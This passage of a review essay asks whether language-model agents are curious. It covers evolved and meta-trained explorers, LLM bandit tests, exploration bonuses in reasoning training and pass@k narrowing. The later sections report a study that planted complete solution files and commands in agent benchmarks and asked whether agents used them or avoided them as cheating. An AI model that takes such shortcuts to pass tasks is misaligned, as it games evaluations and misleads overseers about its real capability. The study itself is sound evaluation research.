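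It is also unclear whether evolution is the right counterpart to the outer loop in animals. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a theory in which both loops operate within one brain. Slow changes in the connections between neurons form the outer loop, and activity in the prefrontal cortex forms the inner one. On that theory, an animal could learn to explore during its own life from tasks it repeatedly encounters.

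Simulations in which evolution acts on learning agents produce results much like those of training. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) simulated populations of 1,000 foragers, each with a ten-node network that predicted food quality from a cue such as colour. A forager lived for 500 steps. It could spend the first part of its life sampling food to improve its predictions, but it gained no energy until it stopped sampling. Foragers that gained more energy had more offspring, and the length of the sampling period could evolve.

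When the cues for good food changed every generation, the sampling period settled at about 17 steps. When they changed slightly once every 100 generations, sampling disappeared, because inherited predictions were good enough. Foragers that lived for only 50 steps were less likely to evolve sampling, and when they did, they sampled for fewer steps but for a larger share of their lives.

The simulations also had a problem like Norman and Clune's. A random network gained nothing from sampling, so sampling could disappear before any network evolved that benefited from it. Kozielska and Weissing prevented this by making every forager sample for 20 steps during the first 10,000 generations. *Born to Learn* (2017) describes a simulation in which evolution stagnated for about 1,000 generations until one network happened to evolve a way of learning from reward.

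In *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits*, Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2026) simulated foragers that chose among eight foods whose values changed halfway through the forager's life. Each forager nearly always picked the food it rated highest, but its starting estimate of the foods' value, the same for all eight, could evolve. That estimate rose to 9.4, although the average food was worth about 1.6. Nearly every food was therefore worth less than the forager expected, so it moved on to another. One forager settled on the best food after 14 trials. Settling made foragers more watchful for predators, and they started exploring again only when a cue signalled that the environment had changed.

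These foragers explored because they inherited a tendency to overestimate what they had not tried, not because they had a drive to seek information or were rewarded for it. But the simulation allowed optimism to evolve and did not allow a reward for information to evolve, so it cannot show which of the two evolution would favour.

### Offering a trained agent useless information

In theory, ideal meta-training produces a policy that seeks information only when doing so increases expected reward. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the trained agent approximates the best possible policy for its range of tasks if its network is flexible enough and training finds the best weights. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found that agents trained on prediction tasks and bandits behaved like such ideal agents and had a similar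 computational structure. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that such an agent responds only to expected reward. It would be indifferent to information it could not use and, unlike the starlings, would not give up food to get it.

The behaviour of real agents partly fits this description. Lange and Sprekeler also trained agents in a maze with a small prize in a fixed place and larger prizes in places that varied. Agents with short lives always went to the small prize. Those with longer lives searched for a large one, took a direct route to it once they had found it, and went to the small prize when too little time remained. Some of Rentschler and Roberts's agents found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

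However, whether an agent stops exploring does not prove whether it has a drive to explore. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward also stopped encouraging exploration once the learner had found its goal. Lange and Sprekeler's agents did worse the more their lifetime in a test differed from their lifetime in training, so an agent trained on long lifetimes might keep exploring in a short one without any such drive, because its policy had never had to adjust.

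None of these experiments offered agents information that they could have learned during training was useless. Wang and colleagues' bandit could be adapted to do this. During training, a light would show whether the target was going to stay put or move after every pull, and a twelfth arm would pay the same range of amounts as the eleventh but reveal nothing. When the light signalled a moving target, the two arms would be equally poor choices. An agent without a drive for information would then have no reason to prefer the eleventh arm to the twelfth, while an agent with one might keep choosing the eleventh, even though it would give up payouts by doing so.

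A preference for the eleventh arm could still be a habit left over from games in which its information was useful. To check, the experimenter could move the informative arm between games, mark it with a symbol, and then teach the agent a new symbol using only games in which the target stayed in place. If the agent then chose the newly marked arm when the target was moving, a habit of pulling one particular arm could not explain the choice. The experimenter could also vary how much reward the agent must give up to get the information. A general habit of gathering information should weaken as the agent trains on more games in which the information is useless and getting it means giving up a lot of reward. A drive could be harder to remove, but training that rewards only results would tend to weaken it too, so the most informative measurement would be how much reward the agent gives up for the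 information before that extra training begins.

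## Judging what pretraining gives a language model

Wang and colleagues' agent learned to pull an informative arm because the information raised its later payouts. Pretraining gives a language model no such incentive, because it rewards only accurate prediction of the next token, and each prediction starts from what the author wrote, whatever the model predicted earlier. Suppose a transcript contains a plumber's question, "Which pipe is leaking?", followed by the customer's reply. The model reads the reply next whether it gave the question a high or low probability, so asking brings no advantage that training could reinforce. Training would have made changing the subject more probable if the plumber had done that instead.

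This argument shows only that pretraining doesn't reward information-seeking for the information it yields. A model could still pick up the habit from the people who wrote the text.

### What a predictor can learn from curious people

To predict detective stories, laboratory notebooks and help forums well, a model has to predict what a curious person would ask next and which answer would satisfy them. Given the start of a notebook, it can then continue with sensible experiments. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to explore from records of reinforcement-learning agents or experts. Imitation can therefore produce exploration, at least when a model is trained on such records. Ordinary text also contains many people who accept the first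 answer they find, and a model learns to imitate them too.

Language models also learn methods of investigation from text, such as how to isolate a fault in a program or balance exploration against exploitation. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that language models were far better than a simpler method at picking a few promising candidates from many possible actions. But a model that knows which actions are worth trying may not be inclined to try them.

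Finally, pretraining produces in-context learning. A model that reads a long list of mostly heads coin tosses gives heads a higher probability on the next toss, so it can learn from evidence that someone else has gathered. Researchers disagree about whether this ability brings a model any closer to curiosity.

### Five conditions for a curious agent

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current language-model agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. Its co-authors include Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding learning progress. The paper points out that a language model in use is a fixed function that maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token. A developer can make unlikely tokens more likely, generate many answers and keep the best, or give the model documents to read. These methods change how the developer samples from the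 function or what goes into it, but not the function itself.

They set five conditions for curiosity and illustrate the difference with an agent that investigates a new material. Suppose the material is an alloy that cracks, and impurities and rapid cooling are equally plausible causes. Bending another ordinary sample would give the same result under either explanation, so the agent would learn nothing. Bending a slowly cooled sample could show which explanation is right, which would give the agent 1 bit of information.

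| Condition | A curious agent | An agent that only samples |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts how its environment will respond | Predicts the result of each test under each explanation | Lists explanations without predicting results |
| Its predictions improve because of what it observes | Revises its explanations after each test | Adds failed tests to its context |
| It acts where it expects to learn | Bends the slowly cooled sample first | Runs the tests in arbitrary order |
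| It keeps the improvement after the context is gone | Uses the revised explanation in later work | Loses what it learned, or stores notes that don't guide its next test |
| It chooses what to investigate | Decides for itself that the cracking needs explaining | Works on the question a person gave it |

An agent needs only the first four to count as curious about a problem someone else has set. The fifth applies to open-ended research. Amayuelas and colleagues think the first four are achievable, and cite WorldLLM, a system that meets them without changing a language model's weights. It keeps plain-language hypotheses about how its world responds, revises them after each round of observations, and uses its prediction errors to decide what to do next. The researchers exclude methods that reward a model for unusual wording in its own answers, because varied output doesn't necessarily teach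 the model anything about the world.

The third condition comes closest to curiosity in the strict sense, since it requires that the prospect of learning influence what the agent does. The fourth seems too demanding, because a person who cannot form lasting memories can still want to know who is at the door. The conclusion about current agents is also stronger than the argument supports. Where the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, Amayuelas and colleagues say that curiosity has not been demonstrated, which leaves open whether it is there. This more cautious conclusion fits many language-model agents, since they have no separate component for predicting their environment.

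### Whether learning in context is enough

An agent's predictions can improve as test results accumulate in its context, and the improvement comes from those results. In-context learning therefore appears to supply what is missing according to the fixed-function argument. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that it can satisfy the first two conditions, but they argue that better predictions do not make an agent choose tests for what those tests would reveal. They add that the improvement disappears once the observations leave the context. They think that changing the prompt or sampling method cannot solve either problem.

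The first part of the reply is right about what in-context learning guarantees, but a network with fixed weights can still seek information. Wang and colleagues' agent had fixed weights during each game, and it gave up reward to get information. A fixed function from history to action can contain the rule "test whatever you are least sure about". Whether it does depends on how the network was trained, and pretraining teaches that rule only to the extent that the writers of the text followed it. A user could also put the rule in the prompt, but the agent might then investigate only because of the instruction.

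One could instead use an in-context learner to measure what an agent has learned and reward the agent accordingly. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is possible. They pretrain a network to predict the next observation in records of random actions in many environments with different hidden rules. They then freeze it and train a second network, the policy, to choose actions. The policy's only reward comes from the frozen network's predictions.

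Let $\theta$ be the hidden rules, $h_t$ the history so far and $s_t$ the next observation. The ideal reward would be the expected information gain $I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t)$, which is how much the observation should reveal about the rules. The frozen network never states its beliefs about the rules, so the researchers estimate the gain by hiding $s_t$ from it and measuring how much worse it predicts everything that follows:

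$$r_t=\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\bigl[\log\rho(s_{t'}\mid h_{t'})-\log\rho(s_{t'}\mid h_{t'\setminus t})\bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability the network assigns, $T$ is the length of the record, and $h_{t'\setminus t}$ is the history with $s_t$ masked. If the network predicts as well as the rules of probability allow, the average reward is

$$E[r_t]=I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t)+A-R.$$

$A$ is how much $s_t$ helps someone who already knows the rules predict the next observation. For example, a robot that learned a building's floor plan long ago can predict that it will see the hall next when it sees that it is in the kitchen. This counts as learning under the reward, although the robot has learned nothing new about the building. $R$ is the information about the rules that $s_t$ provides and later observations do not. $R$ shrinks to zero as the record gets longer, but $A$ does not.

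In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends on the current state as well as the action. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that if outcomes are also partly random, no reward calculated from a finite number of the network's predictions can equal the information gain in every environment. For any such reward formula, they can construct two environments that produce the same average reward although the agent learns more in one of them. The theorem does not rule out a useful approximation.

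The result is positive where an action's outcome depends on the hidden rules but not on the current state, as when a chemist runs each test on a fresh sample. Earlier actions then don't change what later ones do, so $A$ is zero, and the reward approaches the true information gain as more observations follow. The researchers tested this with Mastermind, a game where the player guesses a secret sequence of colours. In a noisy version, whenever a guess included one particular colour, the game replaced it with a random colour before giving feedback. Policies rewarded for surprise gathered less useful clues than random guessing, while policies trained with the formula above still did well.

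In these experiments, pretraining produced a predictor that could identify what was worth learning, but only reward training made the policy look for it. A language-model agent would need both abilities. The predictors were also networks built for each task. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large models trained on broad data are often poorly calibrated, so their predictions may be a less reliable guide to what an agent has learned.

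### Language models at the slot machines

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether three chat models from 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a chat version of Llama 2, would explore without special training. In the harder of two tasks, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds each. In more than 60% of those runs, it stopped choosing the best button early on and never went back to it.

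Only one combination of model and prompt succeeded. It paired GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, listed the average payout from each button so far, and asked it to reason before choosing. Of 40 runs of 200 rounds each, only 3% were failures, meaning that GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half. The failure rate was 12% when GPT-4 got the raw record instead of the averages, and 47% for a simple program that always chose the button with the best average. GPT-4 could evidently explore in this simple task, but only with a good deal of help. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) also found that models often settled early on worse options unless the prompt explicitly told them to explore.

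Later models did better, especially when they could reason at length before answering. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It distinguished random exploration from directed exploration, in which the player chooses an option because its value is uncertain. In a game with two arms and ten rounds, models that reasoned first used both kinds about as much as people did. In a game with four arms and 300 rounds, where the payouts drifted, people were better at directed exploration.

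*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well players gather evidence and how well they use it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to name the biased one. They earned points only for naming it correctly. The researchers calculated how much of each player's shortfall came from pressing uninformative buttons and how much from drawing the wrong conclusion.

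People lost 1.5 percentage points of success through their choice of buttons and 5.8 through their conclusions. Eight models using extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points through their choice of buttons and 2.9 through their conclusions, so they were worse than people at collecting evidence but better at interpreting it. We would expect this pattern if pretraining teaches prediction better than investigation, but the models' later training could have produced it instead.

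Changing only the names of the options gives more direct evidence of pretraining's influence. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The names were either random strings or ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", and the ranks either matched the order of the rewards or reversed it. In the table, 0 means the model always chose the best arm and 1 means it always chose the worst.

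| Model | Random names | Accurate ranks | Reversed ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

A standard algorithm that cannot read the names and gives a bonus to rarely tried arms scored 0.15. With random names, Gemini and Qwen explored about as well as the algorithm. With reversed ranks, Qwen and OLMo mostly stayed with the worst arm, although trying each of the others once would have exposed the error. A model that relies on the name "Highest" has no reason to check the other arms, so the failure looks more like misjudging the value of information than lacking interest in it.

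Qwen and OLMo were also much more likely to try another arm after a negative payout than after a positive one. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models learned from text what size of reward to expect. That is plausible, but all three models had received instruction training, and the main experiment had only ten runs per condition.

### What the models ask about

Bandit tasks reward useful information, so they reveal little about curiosity in the strict sense. *EVOLvE* (2024) introduces a set of bandit tasks in natural language and distinguishes this kind of exploration from curiosity-driven exploration. Other researchers have looked at the questions models ask.

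*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compares questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions written by language models. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3, were told to write questions as someone from each country would. On measures of style such as ambiguity and open-endedness, the models' questions varied less than half as much as people's, and they most resembled questions from Western countries. When the models ranked 16 topics by interest, five of the six rankings correlated negatively with what people had asked about. The sixth, from the smaller Llama 3 model, had a weak positive correlation of 0.17.

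This is a test of imitation. The models wrote questions on request and never received answers, so they had no chance to show interest in them. Another of the researchers' tests came closer to spontaneous curiosity. They gave the smaller Llama 3 model 70 statements that invite a question, such as one about a guest who walks straight into someone's kitchen. The prompt described the model as a curious agent but did not instruct it to ask anything, and the model asked no questions. Versions trained further on people's questions did ask some.

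Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, classified the assistant's questions in four collections of real conversations. They counted "What assumptions are you making?" as curiosity-oriented, but not "What format should I use?" or "Would you like me to continue?". Between 17% and 28% of the questions were curiosity-oriented. GPT-4 and Claude models had higher rates than older open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna, but the models' users and topics also differed. People wrote the assistant's replies in one of the four collections. The replies in the other three came mostly from older chat models, all with training beyond pretraining.

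Borah and colleagues say they measure behaviour, not an inner state. Their categories also don't match the distinction between curiosity and useful information-seeking. For example, a question about format gets the model information it needs, while one about assumptions may prompt the user to think. The percentages are shares of the questions asked, so they don't show how often the models asked questions.

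### What a test of a purely pretrained model would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of pretraining. Guiomar and colleagues list pretrained models among the kinds they tested, but they group their results by how much a model can write before it answers. Their "base" group consists of models limited to a single token, whatever their training.

A proper test would require a model that has had no training after pretraining, and a record of its pretraining text. Chatbot transcripts in that text could pass on habits that other models acquired after their own pretraining, so researchers would need to exclude the transcripts or measure their effect. Because such a model continues documents and may not follow instructions, the test should take the form of a document, such as a laboratory log in which each line gives an experiment and its result. The researchers could measure the probability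 the model assigns to each possible next experiment, carry one out, and add the true result to the log.

At each step, the log would offer two tests with the same expected pay-off, but only one would be informative. The tests should have meaningless names that are swapped between runs, since a model can choose on the basis of names alone. In some logs the information should have no later use, as it had none for the starlings. The researchers should also vary who seems to be writing. If the model favours informative tests in an inquisitive chemist's log but not in a bored clerk's, it is probably imitating the writer. A preference that persisted in the clerk's log would be harder to explain as imitation of that writer.

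Even then, the model might have absorbed a general habit from the writing of curious people. Researchers could test this by training small models from scratch on artificial records that differ only in how the recorded agents explored. If pretraining only copies, a model trained on random actions should continue with random actions, and one trained on inquisitive agents should investigate. If the model trained on random actions favoured informative tests anyway, it could not have copied that preference from its data, and the argument from the training objective would be incomplete.

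## Measuring how post-training changes a language model's exploration

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, can change how a language model explores. Researchers have measured this effect by checking how varied a model's attempts at a problem are and whether an agent uses helpful information it did not expect to find. The two measures can give different results because a model can vary its attempts without learning from them.

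### How rewarding results narrows a model's attempts

In a common form of outcome-based training, a program marks each of the model's attempts at a question right (1) or wrong (0). If $r_i$ is the mark for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ the average mark and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the marks, the attempt's score is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

The update makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero (a small constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the question.

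Suppose a model usually solves geometry problems by algebra and occasionally by drawing an extra line. Both methods work on most training questions, but training reinforces algebra more often because the model uses it more. The model may eventually stop drawing extra lines, and then fail on a problem that requires one.

The model also starts each attempt without any memory of the others. An unusual attempt that rules out a tempting mistake earns no reward, because the model cannot use the discovery in later attempts. This kind of training therefore lacks memory of earlier attempts and credit for later rewards, two of the conditions that Rentschler and Roberts proposed for exploration to emerge.

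### One attempt compared with many

Researchers measure the narrowing with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and each attempt a model makes at either problem has a 10% chance of being right. After training, the model solves the first problem on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

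| Attempts allowed ($k$) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it gets only one attempt, but the original model overtakes it at the seventh.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The researchers compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, among others, with versions given outcome-based training. The trained versions did better at one attempt, but the original models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%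 while pass@256 fell.

With so many attempts, a model might get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in one mathematics set. The original model had answered 25 of these questions correctly at least once, and 24 of them with at least one valid argument. In a separate check of only two problems, the original model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training had made existing solutions more frequent rather than adding new ones.

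Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tracked how many questions a model had solved at least once as training went on, and compared this with the number the original model solved in the same number of attempts. The model in training was ahead at first but eventually fell behind. It also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never solved, where variety is most useful. Those questions produce no reward signal of their own, so the narrowing must have spread from the questions the model had solved.

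Reinforcement learning may still extend the range of problems a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled training did so. In their own tests on five models, ordinary outcome-based training barely changed pass@256 (an average of −0.5 points). They then added worked solutions from a teacher for about 20 problems at or just beyond each model's limit, trained the model by reinforcement again, and repeated the process three times. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the original models. This is evidence that training can extend a model's abilities, but not that the models explored, because the teacher supplied the missing ideas.

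All of these experiments used fairly small open models. Pass@k is also an indirect measure of exploration, because the attempts are usually independent. Given enough attempts, a model that guessed at random among 50 possible answers would score well without seeking any information.

### Paying for unusual answers

Several groups have tried to prevent the narrowing by adapting exploration bonuses developed for game-playing agents. Song and colleagues counted final answers, because a model typically gives fewer than 50 different answers to a mathematics question even over many attempts, whereas the number of possible arguments is enormous. If the model has given an answer $N$ times, the bonus is $1/\sqrt N$. This helped during training but did not consistently improve results on new questions. A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so the model learns nothing by repeating one that the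 program has rejected, yet the bonus still rewards a second and third try.

Subtracting a constant from the bonus gave better results. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the model has given it four times, and a penalty after that. Another version penalises answers that occur more than once in the same batch of attempts. Across four combinations of model and training set, this batch penalty raised pass@32 at the end of training by 1.4 to 4.8 points over ordinary training, and pass@1 by 0.1 to 3.1 points. The version with the constant raised pass@1 by 1.0 to 4.6 points, but lowered pass@32 in one of the four cases.

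The count rewards the model for trying answers it has rarely tried, which can help it discover that one is right. The batch penalty rewards only variety within each batch, so, as Song and colleagues note, a model could satisfy it by giving the same eight wrong answers in every batch.

Two answers can also share a final number but use different methods. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, therefore measured novelty inside the model. They averaged the network's internal activity over each answer to get a list of numbers $h$, and rewarded the answer according to

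$$h^\top\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}h,$$

where the sum covers all the answers in the group and $\lambda$ is a small constant. If seven of eight answers have identical representations and the eighth points in an entirely different direction, each of the seven earns about 1/7 and the eighth earns about 1.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, a Qwen model trained with this bonus did as well in 80 attempts as an ordinarily trained one did in 256. Its answers were also less probable under the original model, so it was doing more than repeating the original's most likely solutions. But the bonus compares each attempt only with others in the same batch, so the model can earn it for an idea it has already tried many times in earlier batches.

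Tuyls and colleagues also used the measure without any training, to choose a varied set of answers from a large pool. This usually reduced the number of answers they had to check before finding a correct one, but it did not help when they generated the pool with a lot of randomness. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel without being correct. If so, this is a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the model produces the noise itself.

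In *CDE* ("Curiosity-Driven Exploration"), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for answers to which it assigned low probability. The bonus is the average of $-\log p$ over the answer's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward so that strange wording could not outweigh correctness. The combined reward therefore favored unusual correct answers most and penalized confident wrong answers most.

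With the bonus, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 20.8% to 23.3% on AIME 2024 and from 21.0% to 23.5% on AIME 2025. Its pass@16 on the 2024 problems rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. However, the bonus helped only when it was phased out or stopped during training. Averaged over four tests, a model with a permanent bonus scored 48.2%, the same as one with no bonus, while a model whose bonus ended abruptly partway through training scored 50.6%.

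Dai and colleagues describe the bonus as the model's own sense of curiosity. Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent's surprise at what it saw in a game, but this bonus rewards the model's surprise at its own sentence, which it can increase by choosing odd words. Amayuelas and colleagues' definition of curiosity excludes such rewards.

Another bonus in the same paper comes closer to rewarding learning. Several small networks estimate how likely a partly written answer is to succeed, and the model gets a larger bonus where their estimates disagree. Their disagreement fell as they trained on more results, so the bonus tracks uncertainty that more data can reduce. With 16 networks, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%.

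### Letting an agent learn from its failures

An agent has a better reason to explore if it can use what it finds. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the agent wrote a short reflection, and both the reflection and the record of the attempt stayed in its input for the next one. If $g_n$ is the reward from attempt $n$, training credited that attempt with

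$$G_n=g_n+\sum_{m>n}\gamma^{\,m-n}g_m.$$

They usually set $\gamma$ to 0.6, so a failed first attempt that led to success on the second earned about 60% of the credit for succeeding straight away. The method includes no bonus for variety or surprise.

They tested it on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; MineSweeper, where the player works out where mines are hidden; and Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table compares it with the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method they tried.

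| Task | Ordinary training: success within 1, 2 and 3 attempts | Training across attempts: success within 1, 2 and 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6%, 43.6%, 44.1% | 42.4%, 52.0%, 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0%, 54.9%, 55.1% | 44.1%, 66.4%, 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4%, 74.6%, 75.2% | 67.8%, 84.4%, 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the new method did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. An agent that gives up some immediate success to gather information would show this pattern, though training for three attempts might also have weakened its first attempt in other ways. The largest gain came in MineSweeper, where the agent has the most to discover. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible, so the agent could learn only which plans fail.

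The untrained model varied its behavior the most, but it solved under 9% of MineSweeper boards in three attempts. Training across attempts preserved more of this variety than ordinary training did, although it rewarded only success. Its benefits also carried over to some unfamiliar tasks. Agents trained across attempts on four kinds of simulated household chore succeeded at two new kinds 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for agents given ordinary training.

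This remedy rewards learning about the world more directly than the others, because information from one attempt can earn reward in the next. It supports reading the prediction as a claim that agents will seek useful information, but it gives no reason to think that an agent would want information it could not use.

### Solutions left in plain sight

An agent can search widely and still ignore what it finds. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle simulated email, music and payments, they added a command with a description that included the words "returns the complete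 solution to this task".

They recorded whether the solution appeared in the agent's input and whether the agent then opened, ran or called it. They use "environmental curiosity" to mean the tendency to investigate unexpected but relevant things. This meaning is broader than curiosity in the strict sense, because the information is extremely useful.

The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further on command-line tasks. Each made ten attempts per task. The last column gives the share of attempts in which the model used the solution, counting only attempts in which it saw the solution.

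| Benchmark and model | Saw the solution | Used it | Used it, of those that saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench, Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench, Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
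| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld, Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most attempts, agents ignore the solutions they discover. This holds for SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models used most of the solutions they saw. The Terminal-Bench prompt also included an instruction to investigate every file agents discovered, so they were partly following instructions when they opened the solution. The AppWorld prompt included an instruction to read the list of commands, which explains why nearly all agents saw the solution but makes their failure to use it more striking.

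Using the planted solutions would have helped. gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of tasks in one attempt on the original Terminal-Bench and 55.9% with solutions planted. On AppWorld, where it almost never called the command, its success rate rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%.

Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them less likely to use the solution. Engländer and colleagues tested two models on SWE-Bench, each with two different agent programs. Agents that had only a command line used the solution between 1.1 and 2.1 times as often as agents that also had the editor. They suspect that the editor triggers a habit of getting straight to work. The editor also raised success in all four cases, so agents that had it needed less help. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because gpt-oss-120b, running in one of the programs without the editor, solved only 12% of the tasks and still used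 the solution in only 16% of attempts.

On Terminal-Bench, more reasoning increased how often gpt-oss-120b used the solution, from 11.1% of attempts at its low reasoning setting to 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. This was partly because it encountered the solution more often, but the share of encountered solutions that it used also rose, from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any setting.

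The researchers trained one version of Command A on a broad set of command-line tasks and another on the narrower AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld, the narrow version succeeded more often in one attempt (44.2% compared with 34.5%), but the broad version succeeded slightly more often within ten (69.0% compared with 66.7%). The narrow version was also less likely to use a planted solution at least once in ten attempts (26.9% compared with 41.5%).

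On Terminal-Bench, the narrow version used the solution in 40.8% of attempts and the broad version in 50.3%. The gap arose because narrow training made the model less likely to come across the solution. Once they had seen it, both versions used it about 63% of the time.

In this further training, the models imitated successful attempts by gpt-oss-120b rather than learning by reinforcement. The researchers kept only the shortest success for each task, which would tend to remove detours. They did not compare any model with a purely pretrained version, which could not have worked as an agent. The results therefore do not show whether post-training suppressed an interest in unexpected things or pretraining never produced one. Three attempts to train the missing behaviour into the models failed.

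The agents' behavior nearly refutes the pay-off reading, since they ignored easily available information that would have helped them. But under that reading agents may need time to adapt, and nothing suggests that these models were trained in environments where the answer was left in plain view. They may have learned, correctly for their training tasks, that unexpected files are rarely worth opening. The models also date from 2025, so their rates may not apply to the stronger agents of late 2026.

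### Whether the agents were avoiding cheating

To check whether agents saw the solution but declined to use it out of conscientiousness, Engländer and colleagues examined the attempts in which agents did not use it. They had GLM-4.7 read what the agent wrote in the three turns after each time it saw the solution, then classify the attempt. In 50% of these attempts by gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution, and in another 44.6% it mentioned the solution but made no plan to investigate it. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 each left it unmentioned in more than 96% of such attempts. No agent rejected the solution as a trap, and at most 4.9% said they preferred their own approach.

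The classification had no category for agents that considered using the file cheating. An agent that said so would probably have been counted as preferring its own approach, so openly stated scruples were rare. Unstated scruples are harder to rule out, especially in the 44.6% of cases where gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution and moved on.

Renaming the file gives better evidence on whether agents avoided it because the word "solution" suggested cheating. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 37.5% of attempts when it was called README.md and 37.1% when it was called solution.sh. Asking the agent to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant raised use to 53.3%, and telling it to run the file raised use to 95%. Most of the failures therefore look like inattention. Future tests could avoid confusing inattention with reluctance to cheat by planting a useful clue that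 no one would consider cheating. This will matter more as developers train agents not to take shortcuts.

### Curiosity as a trained character trait

Some developers deliberately train models to have a curious character. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes how the company wants them to think and behave, lists curiosity among the traits it hopes they will have. If a model trained towards that description expresses fascination with a puzzle, or responds to a user's work with a thoughtful question, the training is the most likely explanation, so the response is not evidence that language models become curious by default. A denial of curiosity would be no more informative if the developer had trained the model to deny having feelings.

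Besides changing how a model talks, such training might give it a motive that affects what it investigates when nothing depends on the answer. That would count as curiosity in the strict sense, but the model would have it because a developer chose it.

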